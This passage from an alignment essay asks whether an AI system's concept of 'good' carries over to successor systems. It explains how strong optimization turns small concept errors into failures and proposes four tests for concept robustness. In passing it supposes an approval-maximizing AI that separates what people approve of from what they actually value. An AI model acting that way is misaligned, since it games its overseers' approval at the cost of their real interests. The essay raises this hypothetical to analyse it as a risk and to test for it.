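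The source of the agreement matters once a safety argument must also cover the successors to today's networks. Successors may have new architectures and may learn from data that other AI systems produced. If today's networks share our concept of "good" only because of their design and training, we have no reason to expect it in a successor that lacks either. If the concept is redundant in any data about people, or a system needs it to deal with people at all, we have some reason to expect that successors will at least have it.

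Even when the class stays the same, an error rate that would be negligible in a classifier can be fatal in a system that optimizes strongly by searching through many options. Suppose a system's concept of a good action agrees with ours on 999 of every 1,000 actions but rates the remaining one above any truly good action. If the system considers one action at random, it goes wrong 0.1% of the time. If it considers 100 and chooses the one it rates highest, it goes wrong about 9.5% of the time, and if it considers 10,000, it almost always goes wrong.

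A concept that comes from the world isn't safe from this either, because an optimizer can change the environment in which the concept was natural. If someone heats one corner of a box of gas, the gas has no single temperature for a while. Similarly, what people value and what they approve of usually coincide, partly because few people work hard to separate them, but a system that maximizes approval would. If decisions are handed over to such systems, *E* therefore has to include the environments they could create, and evidence from the present environment may not be enough.

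### Tests

Four kinds of test could show how far a concept's naturalness extends.

- **Change the bias.** Researchers can train learners with different architectures, training methods and earlier documents on the same data, and check whether the concept survives. A commenter on Kulveit's post suggested training one learner on another's outputs and seeing whether the two generalize alike. Disagreement on new cases would then reveal a difference in bias, since the second learner got its labels from the first.
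- **Raise the capability.** As networks become more capable, the translation between their concepts and ours could stay short, as Wentworth expects, or grow, as he thinks Yudkowsky's view implies. The test has to include reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", because even Yudkowsky expects some agreement about electrons.
- **Optimize against the concept.** Researchers can search for situations that a system rates as good and that people, on reflection, do not. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a flaw. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the original attack on the multi-resolution network by retraining the last layer so that every image had a misclassified neighbour. The attack passed only 60% of these checks. A test of a system's concept of "good" would need planted flaws as well.
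- **Change the ontology.** Researchers can teach a system a better theory of some subject and see whether the concept still picks out the same things. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. When they came to explain it by the motion of molecules, they kept temperature and gave up caloric, so a system with a goal about caloric would have had nothing left to pursue. Wentworth warns that a target may fall apart in this way if the system handles such shifts badly.

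A concept could pass each of these tests separately and still fail them in combination. A successor might have a new architecture, greater capability, stronger optimization and a better theory of the world at once, so researchers would also have to test several of these changes together.
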